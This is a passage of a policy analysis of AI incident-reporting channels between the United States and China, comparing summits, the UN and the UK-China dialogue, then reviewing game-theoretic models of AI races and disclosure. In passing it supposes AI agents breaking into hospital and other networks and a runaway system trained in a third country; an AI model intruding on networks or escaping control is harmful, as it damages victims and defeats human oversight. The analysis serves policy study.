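Elmgren and Koh want to start with two countries partly to keep other governments' agendas out. A larger group would also find it harder to reach agreement and keep secrets. Suppose each government has a 95 percent chance of accepting a draft agreement and a 2 percent chance of leaking a secret in a given year. With two governments, the chance that both accept is about 90 percent and the chance of a leak is about 4 percent. With twenty, the chance that all accept falls to 36 percent and the chance of a leak rises to 33 percent. This rough calculation exaggerates the difference, since allies often follow each other's lead. But secrecy matters here, because an early incident report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

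Forums of many countries have their own advantages. Mengesha points out that the IAEA's standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents let governments interpret a report quickly, without renegotiating what the words mean during a crisis. Such terms become more useful as more countries adopt them. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

A large forum can also keep two rivals in contact when they have fallen out. In November 2022 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali, where both were attending a summit of the G20 group of large economies, and agreed to resume the climate talks that China had suspended over Taiwan. Biden and Xi also discussed AI around the yearly summits of Asia-Pacific leaders in 2023 and 2024, as did Xi and Donald Trump in November 2026. The leaders were already travelling to the same place, and meeting there is politically easier than making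 a special visit. The forums' own declarations had little to do with these talks. A government can still leave a large body, as the United States did when it left the WHO.

### The summits and the testing network

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China attended. The summit's declaration called for international cooperation but did not set up a hotline (Europeans TODAY, *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*, 2026). The work around the summit mattered more than the declaration. Britain announced a government institute to study the most advanced models, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that Britain and the United States signed agreements on shared safety standards. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began leading a series of scientific reports for the summits. At the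 next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was instead about showing commitment to faster AI development, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, and the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. China signed the Paris declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed the very general declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The two governments have signed the same summit text mainly when it committed them to little.

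The international network of government AI safety institutes does more technical work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists its founders as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China was not among them. Members have jointly tested models to check whether different institutes get the same results. In late 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name in favour of measurement and evaluation.

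Belfield hoped the network would grow into an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safeguards and check whether countries followed them. Countries without a certified system of AI regulation would be unable to import the most advanced chips. Beijing would probably see this as American export controls under another name. The network is better suited to sharing sensitive tests among governments that already trust each other. China's absence makes that easier, but it also means governments can't use the network to reach Beijing in an emergency.

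### The United Nations and China's proposed body

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists, who serve in a personal capacity and review research on AI's effects outside the military. The other is a global dialogue, scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

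The UN panel summarises evidence but does not investigate incidents or pass on warnings. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, see two risks for global AI governance. One is "hollowness", which they apply to new UN mechanisms such as the panel. The other is that rival regimes, one led by the G7 group of rich democracies and one by China, could split technical standards.

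At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other's failures. This is closer to aviation safety, where investigators publish what went wrong, than to an alert line.

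China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way for developing countries to share in AI's benefits. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping promoted similar themes at the opening of Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2026, calling for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI. Such a body could spread Chinese technical standards and pay for training. It would be a poor place to handle incidents involving American models, because Washington is unlikely to join a Chinese-led organisation while the White House rejects global governance of AI.

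### Britain's dialogue with China

Britain has its own official talks with China on AI. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) urged the British foreign secretary to pursue the subject in Beijing as one of the few openings for cooperation. The two governments held a dialogue there on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired it, according to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). China's AI regulator, the CAC, and the British technology department, which houses the AI Security Institute, also attended. Sun and Jones apparently chaired a second round exactly a year later, according to *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (MLex, 2026).

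Both meetings took place in the gap between the American dialogue with China in May 2024 and its revival in September 2026. Britain therefore gave Chinese officials, including some who might one day respond to an American alert, practice in discussing AI with a Western government. There is no public evidence that Britain carried messages between Washington and Beijing.

The published results of the 2025 meeting were modest. The two sides agreed to keep in touch on global AI governance, carry out a UN agreement on digital technology and help developing countries build their skills, but they did not announce an incident channel. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service (SIS, or MI6) called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China but announced no agreement or timetable. She also praised "quiet channels" to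 adversaries, who she thought were often just as worried about the changes in the world.

Britain is an awkward go-between because it is a close American ally and accuses China of hacking. In the autumn of 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre reportedly judged it highly likely that China would often use AI in hacking operations by 2028. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that such claims would damage mutual trust and Britain's credibility in AI safety cooperation, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She did not threaten to end the dialogue. But if Washington and Beijing stopped talking over a cyberattack, Britain would probably have taken Washington's side already. A country such as Singapore might find it easier to pass on a message, although it knows less about the most advanced models.

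### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker and said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He wants the 2027 summit in Manchester to agree a "Manchester Compact". The G20 has 19 member countries plus the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China but leaves out most small states.

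The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, gives the compact four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
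4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first should be the easiest to agree on, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control and Trump has accepted "minimum guardrails". The fourth is so broad that almost any government could already claim to follow it.

The second would be the most useful to an incident channel, because a common duty on developers to report quickly would give Washington and Beijing more to pass on. But the statement doesn't specify which incidents would count, how fast developers would have to report them, or whether one government would have to tell another. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may fill some of the gaps.

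Independent checks will be the hardest to negotiate, because they could show foreigners how a model works. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which might help governments that can't test models themselves. But the institute's capacity is limited. Metreweli said it receives 0.004 percent of global AI spending, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026).

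Britain is also asking others to accept rules that it has not yet put into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill. A pending cybersecurity bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham's statement mentions no similar legal duty for an AI developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network.

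Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the plan. Under the American presidency, the group's main AI text, reproduced in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), has been about growth. It opens with AI's promise for productivity, industry and small businesses. China would rather work through the UN.

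G20 leaders also have a history of endorsing AI principles without building much on them. In 2019, they backed a set drawn from the OECD's. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi later asked the group for a global compact with human oversight, transparency and safety by design, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. Another declaration on human control is the most likely result in Manchester. Agreeing on a deadline for reporting incidents, or a list of offices to receive the reports, would achieve much more.

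### Would other countries dilute the agenda?

The Barbados summit on AI safety shows how an agenda can broaden. Participants asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips, and the final call to action included a request for more investment in AI in developing countries. The requests for chips and investment are reasonable, but they would not help a duty officer find out whose AI agent was inside a hospital's network, and they take up officials' time that could go to other work.

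Still, a country with no frontier AI company has little reason to spend effort on rules for such companies unless it gets something in return. Belfield's proposed agency would combine safeguards with access to technology, as the nuclear agency does. Some of what looks like dilution of the agenda may therefore be needed to get poorer countries to take part. Small meetings can lose focus too, as the British-Chinese talks did when they drifted towards general statements about development.

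The complaint about fairness grew louder in 2026. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, writes that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, Anthropic's leading model, caused a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. Governments that had assumed they could always buy the best models had to consider that Washington might stop them. If the United States and China also shared warnings only with each other, other countries would be exposed to the accidents without warning. Beijing makes a version of this argument. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that a spokesman said in September that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone. China still agreed to the bilateral channel within two weeks.

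A more practical objection is that the two governments may need a third country's help. If a laboratory there trained a runaway system, as in one of Ruhl's scenarios, the government most able to send in police or cut the laboratory's power would not be part of the channel. Open models make such cases more likely. Chen and Gu note that anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If criminals in Brazil ran a copy on servers in Malaysia, the first useful evidence would probably come from those two countries, because the developer and the CAC might not see anything.

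Critics of large forums are right that the alert line would be slower and less private with twenty governments on it. But the line needs a way to bring in other countries quickly when an incident affects them.

### Which tasks suit which format

| Task | Best format | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent alerts about American or Chinese systems | The two governments | Speed and secrecy matter most |
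| Warning a third country that an agent is in its networks | A direct message from the agent's home government | The victim can start repairs, and others need not know the details |
| A common incident form and severity scale | A small group drafts, many countries adopt | Wide use makes the terms more valuable |
| Sensitive tests for hacking or weapons skills | Institutes from countries that trust each other | The tests could help a rival |
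| Reviews of the scientific evidence | The UN panel or Bengio's reports | Governments are more likely to accept findings from a mixed group |
| Lessons from past incidents | A large forum | Most countries can learn from them, and there is no hurry |
| Computing power and training for poorer countries | The UN and development banks | The countries that need help should have a say |

The second task needs very few formal arrangements. Governments could start with a list of contact points, like those the 1986 nuclear convention requires, and a promise to use it. In the Medicare case, a message from Washington to a staffed office in Canberra would at least not have waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox.

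Large forums could also prepare for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a serious AI crisis could make governments willing to accept rules they now resist, if someone has already drafted them. It recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty texts, in modules that countries could adopt quickly, with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks. Governments adopted the nuclear convention five months after Chernobyl, which supports the idea that they can move fast after a disaster. With more time, drafters might have given it a clearer threshold, or they might have argued over one for years.

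Other countries can also copy a two-country agreement. After the American and Soviet navies signed their Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, Britain, West Germany, France and others eventually made similar agreements with Moscow. They could copy rules that had already worked for more than a decade. If Washington and Beijing published their incident form and threshold but kept their messages confidential, other governments could copy the form and threshold for their own AI agreements.

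## In theory, does more communication slow a technology race?

More communication can slow a race or speed it up. In mathematical models of technology races, knowing more about each other makes rivals more careful in some cases and reckless in others. The effect depends largely on whether the message is about capability (how advanced the sender's technology is), danger (what could go wrong with it) or intent (what the sender plans to do next).

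The models are games in which each player does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do. They show which assumptions an argument for disclosure depends on, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

### A race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that several later researchers have extended. Teams compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI. The model has four parts:

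- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum.
- Safety is a number from 0 to 1 that each team chooses. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.
- Disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's safety. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.
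- Enmity is how much a team minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams race with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows any capability, even its own, they have no reason to act differently. Both choose the same safety, and each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Each extra win is worth the chance that the team's AI doesn't cause a disaster, which equals the team's safety. But the risk of disaster also rises by one point in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety is one half, so the disaster risk is 50 percent.

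If both teams know both capabilities, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, its score is 0.6. The other team would then choose a safety just under 0.2 and win, since losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by limiting its safety to the gap between the capabilities, 0.1, which makes the risk of disaster 90 percent. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the gap is 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the average risk is about 67 percent.

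Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. For a channel between governments, though, these two kinds of knowledge need to be considered separately. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice in this example is to set its safety at half that capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the disaster risk is again 67 percent. The whole increase from 50 percent therefore comes from teams learning about their own capability. Telling each team its rival's capability as well makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer, but doesn't change the average risk.

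Governments and companies already know roughly how good their own technology is, so a channel can only add knowledge of the rival. Calculations using the same formulas with other settings show that this knowledge can help or hurt.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
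| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams are less hostile to each other, openness makes the race safer, because a team that is well behind would rather let its rival win safely than gamble. When the maximum capability is higher, talent matters more than cutting corners, and openness makes recklessness more common. The leader of an open race is reckless whenever its rival is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak, the only case in which the winner of a secret race is reckless.

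### Close rivals and distant ones

In that model the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added it to a version in which the players are states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead (its capability minus its safety, compared with its rival's) and on a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race:

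chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 5 and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 20. In a highly decisive race, a small cut in safety can therefore decide who wins.

When states learn that they are far apart in capability, they compete less because cutting corners would hardly change who wins, but when they learn that they are close, they cut safety drastically. In a race that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, which is higher when luck matters less, was above about 6. Below that, luck mattered enough that even close rivals gained little from cutting corners, and they raised their safety quickly when they could see each other's capabilities. The figure of 6 applies only to these settings,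 and nobody knows how to measure *m* for AI.

Governments' beliefs about whether a lead in AI would be decisive may matter more than whether it actually would be. Officials who think the first country to build self-improving AI will dominate permanently would be frightened to learn that a rival is close, while those who expect a lead of a few months to disappear soon would be much less alarmed. Talks that corrected an exaggerated belief in a decisive lead could reduce the pressure to race without anyone disclosing a capability.

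Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The US had known about the Soviet programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. The launch made it public that the race was close, and this sped the race up. Eisenhower made speed a priority, and an American satellite followed within four months.

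Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of harmful secrecy is less convincing. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted about them, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think openness might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965. It built most of them after it knew it was ahead, so it evidently had other reasons for the build-up.

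### Laggards who gamble

Close races look safer in a different model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. At each stage, they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A state can also deploy a weaker version that it already knows how to handle.

Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, while two who are level can each hope to win honestly. The dangerous runner is somewhat behind and can win only by cutting a corner. Similarly, a state that is somewhat behind will gamble on technology it barely understands if enmity is high and its early version has a decent chance of working. Catching up lets that state get the same performance more safely, so the shared risk falls. If enmity is low or the lagging state is too weak to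 win by gambling, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

The two models disagree about close races mainly because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, capability is fixed and precautions only slow a state down. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that waits may learn to make the technology both safer and more powerful, so evenly matched rivals have a reason to be patient. Frontier AI has some features of both. Developers learn to control a model better with time, but a rival may release a stronger one next month.

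Some experimental evidence supports the idea of the reckless laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their position in the race and their earlier dealings with each other. Their general taste for risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once these factors were taken into account. The analyses were exploratory, and people playing a game are not governments, but the results fit the view that competition can make cautious people take risks.

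Information about AI capabilities is most dangerous when it shows a capable rival that it is slightly behind. A government can't avoid this by sharing only the comparisons that would calm its rival, because the rival will soon start drawing conclusions from what the government leaves out.

### When a warning is also news of progress

Warnings about danger look easier to share, since both sides want to avoid a disaster. But a warning can reveal capability indirectly. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies this problem for two competing AI laboratories. (This is Haotian Ding of Renmin University in Beijing, not Jeffrey Ding, who studied the locks on nuclear weapons.)

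Laboratory A tests a model and may find proof that it can do something dangerous. It can stay silent or publish a warning, which lets outside defenders repair the weakness. Laboratory B sees the warning and decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up. The warning proves only the danger and contains no performance figures. But advanced projects turn up dangerous findings more often, so B takes the warning as a sign that A may be ahead. Five quantities determine what happens:

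- *q* is the chance that A is advanced, given that it has found the danger.
- *u* is how likely B must think it is that A is advanced before speeding up pays.
- *b* is what A gains from warning, including a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward.
- *K_L* is A's loss if B speeds up while A has made little progress.
- *K_H* is A's larger loss if B speeds up while A is advanced and has a valuable lead.

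If *q* is no higher than *u*, a warning never provokes B. The proof of danger makes speeding up less attractive, and the hint of progress is too weak to outweigh it. If *q* is higher than *u*, B speeds up after a warning with probability *b*/*b*†, or with certainty if *b* is at least *b*†. The threshold is

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*).

If the losses are 1 and 2, with *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, the threshold is 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. B therefore speeds up after 2/4, or 50 percent, of warnings.

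B speeds up only some of the time because its reaction affects which laboratories warn it. Suppose that preparing a warning reduces A's payoff by between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. An advanced laboratory expects to lose 1 from B's reaction (half of 2), so warning is worth 1 to it before counting the preparation, and it warns in 10 percent of cases. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose only 0.5 and warns in 15 percent of cases. Advanced laboratories make 60 percent of the dangerous findings, so each group sends half of the warnings. B therefore thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory, and at that probability speeding up and not speeding up are equally good for B. If B sped up more often, advanced laboratories would send a smaller share of the warnings, and speeding up in response would no longer be worthwhile.

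Rewarding laboratories for warnings can make B more likely to accelerate. If a subsidy raised *b* from 2 to 3, laboratories would publish 50 percent more warnings, but B would speed up after 75 percent of them. The chance that a dangerous finding leads B to accelerate would rise from 6 to 13.5 percent. An official who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because half of the warnings would still come from advanced laboratories.

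Ding still finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident when A gains only from that lower risk. A shares the risk, so it would keep quiet if it expected B's reaction to do more harm than the repairs did good. Warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk when A also wants money or publicity. Something similar could happen between governments if one sent warnings to earn credit before a summit or a concession in trade talks.

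The model's central mechanism is plausible but hard to observe. Ding begins with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which both warned of a danger and advertised an advance. Public records don't show whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule, but they do include a case of a laboratory reacting to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it started work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

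### What a confidential channel changes

Ding then lets A warn the defenders without B finding out. If A can warn them only this way and the warning never leaks, B keeps to its schedule. Laboratories in the example would then report 20 percent of their dangerous findings instead of 12 percent, as long as a confidential warning helped the defenders as much as one B knew about.

A confidential warning will usually reach fewer defenders, so suppose that it is worth 1.8 to A instead of 2, and that A can warn either publicly or confidentially. An advanced laboratory that chooses confidentiality gives up 0.2 but avoids the loss of 2 it would suffer if B sped up. The two routes are therefore equally good for it when B speeds up after 10 percent of public warnings, and the system settles at that rate, down from 50 percent. Laboratories report about 18 percent of their findings, and advanced laboratories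 send about 30 percent of their warnings confidentially.

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not be confidential in Ding's sense, which requires that the competitor never see the message, because the competitor's government would receive it. Keeping the message out of the newspapers would stop other countries from reacting, but not China or the United States. The nearest equivalent to a confidential message would be an alert sent straight to the operator of a threatened network. A government could also ask an independent body to pass on the fix without saying whose model had found the flaw. Or the recipient's emergency specialists could promise to keep reports from their country's AI companies, though the sender would have little way to check that they did.

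Many incident reports would reveal less than the warnings in this model. If an American AI agent is already inside a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese specialists can judge its ability from the damage. If the United States admits that the agent came from an American test, they learn who built it but little more about what it can do. Disclosure hurts a country's competitive position more when the other side has not noticed the danger.

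### Can danger deter, and can safety backfire?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals may not slow down even if they learn that disaster is more likely or more terrible than they had thought. Suppose that whichever government deploys an AI system first has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of a disaster that does 1,000 worth of harm to each side. A government that is certain its rival will go ahead expects −120 if it deploys first (80 minus 200) and −200 if it waits, because the rival's disaster would hurt it just as much, so it deploys. If the disaster were twice as bad, the figures would be −320 and −400, and deploying would still be better by 80. The expected harm from the disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the decision.

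The argument holds only if the rival will go ahead whatever happens. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth 0 and is the better choice. News of danger can then matter a great deal, but only if each government believes that its own restraint will affect what the other does. Tan treats acceleration as the default once a race is under way, which is too pessimistic when two governments are still talking, though it fairly describes a government that has concluded its rival won't wait.

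Sharing a remedy along with the warning can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer sometimes raises the total risk, because states then use versions they would otherwise have avoided. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, two states could both avoid the most powerful version if each use of it carried more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, they always used the most powerful version they could build. Cutting the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

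This is a better argument against sharing small safety improvements than against sharing safety research in general. Once both states use the most powerful version, any further safety improvement reduces the risk. States reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so bitter rivals may have more to gain from sharing safety knowledge than mild ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest that where states are still holding back, researchers might wait to share a safety improvement until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially.

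### Seeing a rival stop

A promise to slow down is useful if the other side can see whether it is kept. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Beyond a certain point, each would prefer to stop as long as the other does.

If two competing companies can each see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. A company that stops at that limit knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. If the rival would find out only after a long delay, it may keep racing until then, which makes stopping alone a poor choice. Racing forever can then be each company's best response to the other doing the same, and disaster is eventually certain if both do so.

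Trust matters as well as speed. Fudenberg and Koh suppose each company thinks its rival may be a fanatic that never stops racing. When trust is low, both companies always race until disaster. When trust is high, two sensible companies almost always stop. In between, they may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster monitoring can do harm here. A company that would quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. If monitoring is faster still, stopping first becomes safe again.

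In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can pause and restart rather than stop for good, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, even without an agreement. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist, because each company races if it expects a race and holds back if it expects restraint.

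Neither paper models negotiations, but talks should have the best chance in the intermediate case. Two governments that would both rather hold back may still race because each expects the other to race. Talks could change that expectation without either side giving anything up. They would do little if the risk were so low that both preferred to race, and a leader already pausing out of fear would not need them.

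Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their models. A company that can develop a model internally for months without anyone seeing it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

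This differs from the finding that openness makes close rivals reckless because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once, so information about a rival can only help them decide how far to cut it. Players who meet repeatedly can also use the information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. A government that publishes its capabilities when the two sides have no shared understanding of what either will do is closer to the single-choice case. The same disclosure could support restraint if both governments had already said how they would respond to it.

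### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also offer technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states racing towards a breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. Research brings smaller useful discoveries along the way, but it also causes accidents that hurt both states. The leader offers to hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one if the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes. The laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

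When the smaller discoveries are valuable and the final prize is large, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a narrow range. In one simulation, the leader had to be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard preferred to race because it had a good chance of overtaking. With a gap of three or more, the laggard posed too little threat for the leader to pay it off.

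If the leader paid the laggard in cash to stop its research, the leader would draw further ahead until it no longer had to fear a race, and it might then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to resume its research. Stafford and Trager found that this deal can also survive some secrecy. It held in some cases where the leader couldn't see whether the laggard was doing research, and in others where the laggard couldn't see the leader's discoveries.

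Their real example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Washington and Moscow had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries that could have built a bomb within years objected to giving up that option for nothing, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear power. The bargain probably helped persuade some of them to join, but its overall effect is disputed. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons.

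The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for a deal between the two leading AI powers. The two superpowers offered it to weaker countries and kept their own weapons. A similar AI deal would require either Washington or Beijing to leave the most important breakthrough to the other, and the closer the race, the less reason either has to accept. The treaty is a better model for a deal in which both might offer third countries access to useful AI in return for not building the most dangerous kinds.

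Sharing the prize instead of the knowledge may suit near-equals better, because it reduces enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models AI companies that can promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that both companies value as highly as their own profits, the effect on their choices is the same as halving enmity. In the first worked example, halving enmity cuts the risk with public capabilities from 67 to 42 percent. Bova and colleagues also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the promise after learning who was ahead. Governments could share medicines or cheap computing power this way, but not a military advantage.

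### Where states differ from the players

Ding's players are companies, whereas a government on a hotline doesn't set the pace of research directly. A warning from Washington would speed up Chinese development only if officials in Beijing passed on what they had inferred to companies that could act on it. American companies also race one another, so a president who promised restraint would need a way to hold all of them to it. But a government can do things that a company can't, such as moving money and chips to a national project after a single alarming message.

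A government may already know much of what a message reveals about a rival's capability, either from spying or from testing publicly available AI models. This makes both the calming and the spurring effects of communication smaller. But states can also sabotage or attack their rivals, so a disclosure that persuades a laggard to give up in a theoretical race might, in a real crisis, persuade it to strike before the leader's advantage becomes permanent.

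In most of these models, only the winner can cause a disaster. With AI agents, a company that is losing the race can cause one too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the states in their model took less care, because each got less of the benefit of its own caution. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they also assumed that no state would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. A few officials might, and information about danger would do little to restrain them.

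The assumption that messages are true is the most likely to fail. In some of the models, each side's real capabilities are public, and Ding's warnings come with proof. But a government can exaggerate its progress to discourage a rival, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, or understate it to avoid provoking one. It can also promise a pause and keep working in secret. A rival that expects this will discount any reassurance it can't check, so reassuring messages depend on verification more than alarming ones do.

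## In practice, could these talks ease the competition between the United States and China?

Neither government has said it wants to slow AI down. On the morning of his September summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China did too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department). Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's Treasury secretary was meanwhile proposing a formal channel to Beijing.

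That secretary, Scott Bessent, has been more careful. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he said in his November speech that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but could reconcile competition with responsibility. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes an interview after the Shenzhen summit in which he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the military agreement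 would work.

Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, which *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) contrasted with Trump's case for unfettered development. But Xi has not asked for slower development either, and looser American chip controls were among his main requests in September. When American executives proposed a slowdown, Beijing called it fearmongering, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

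### Chips and copied models

Both governments kept competing while they talked. Washington restricts exports of the chips that developers need to train and run large models. It had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips each, but very few arrived. Stan reported in September that Chinese customs was still blocking them, and Bessent said in November that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own.

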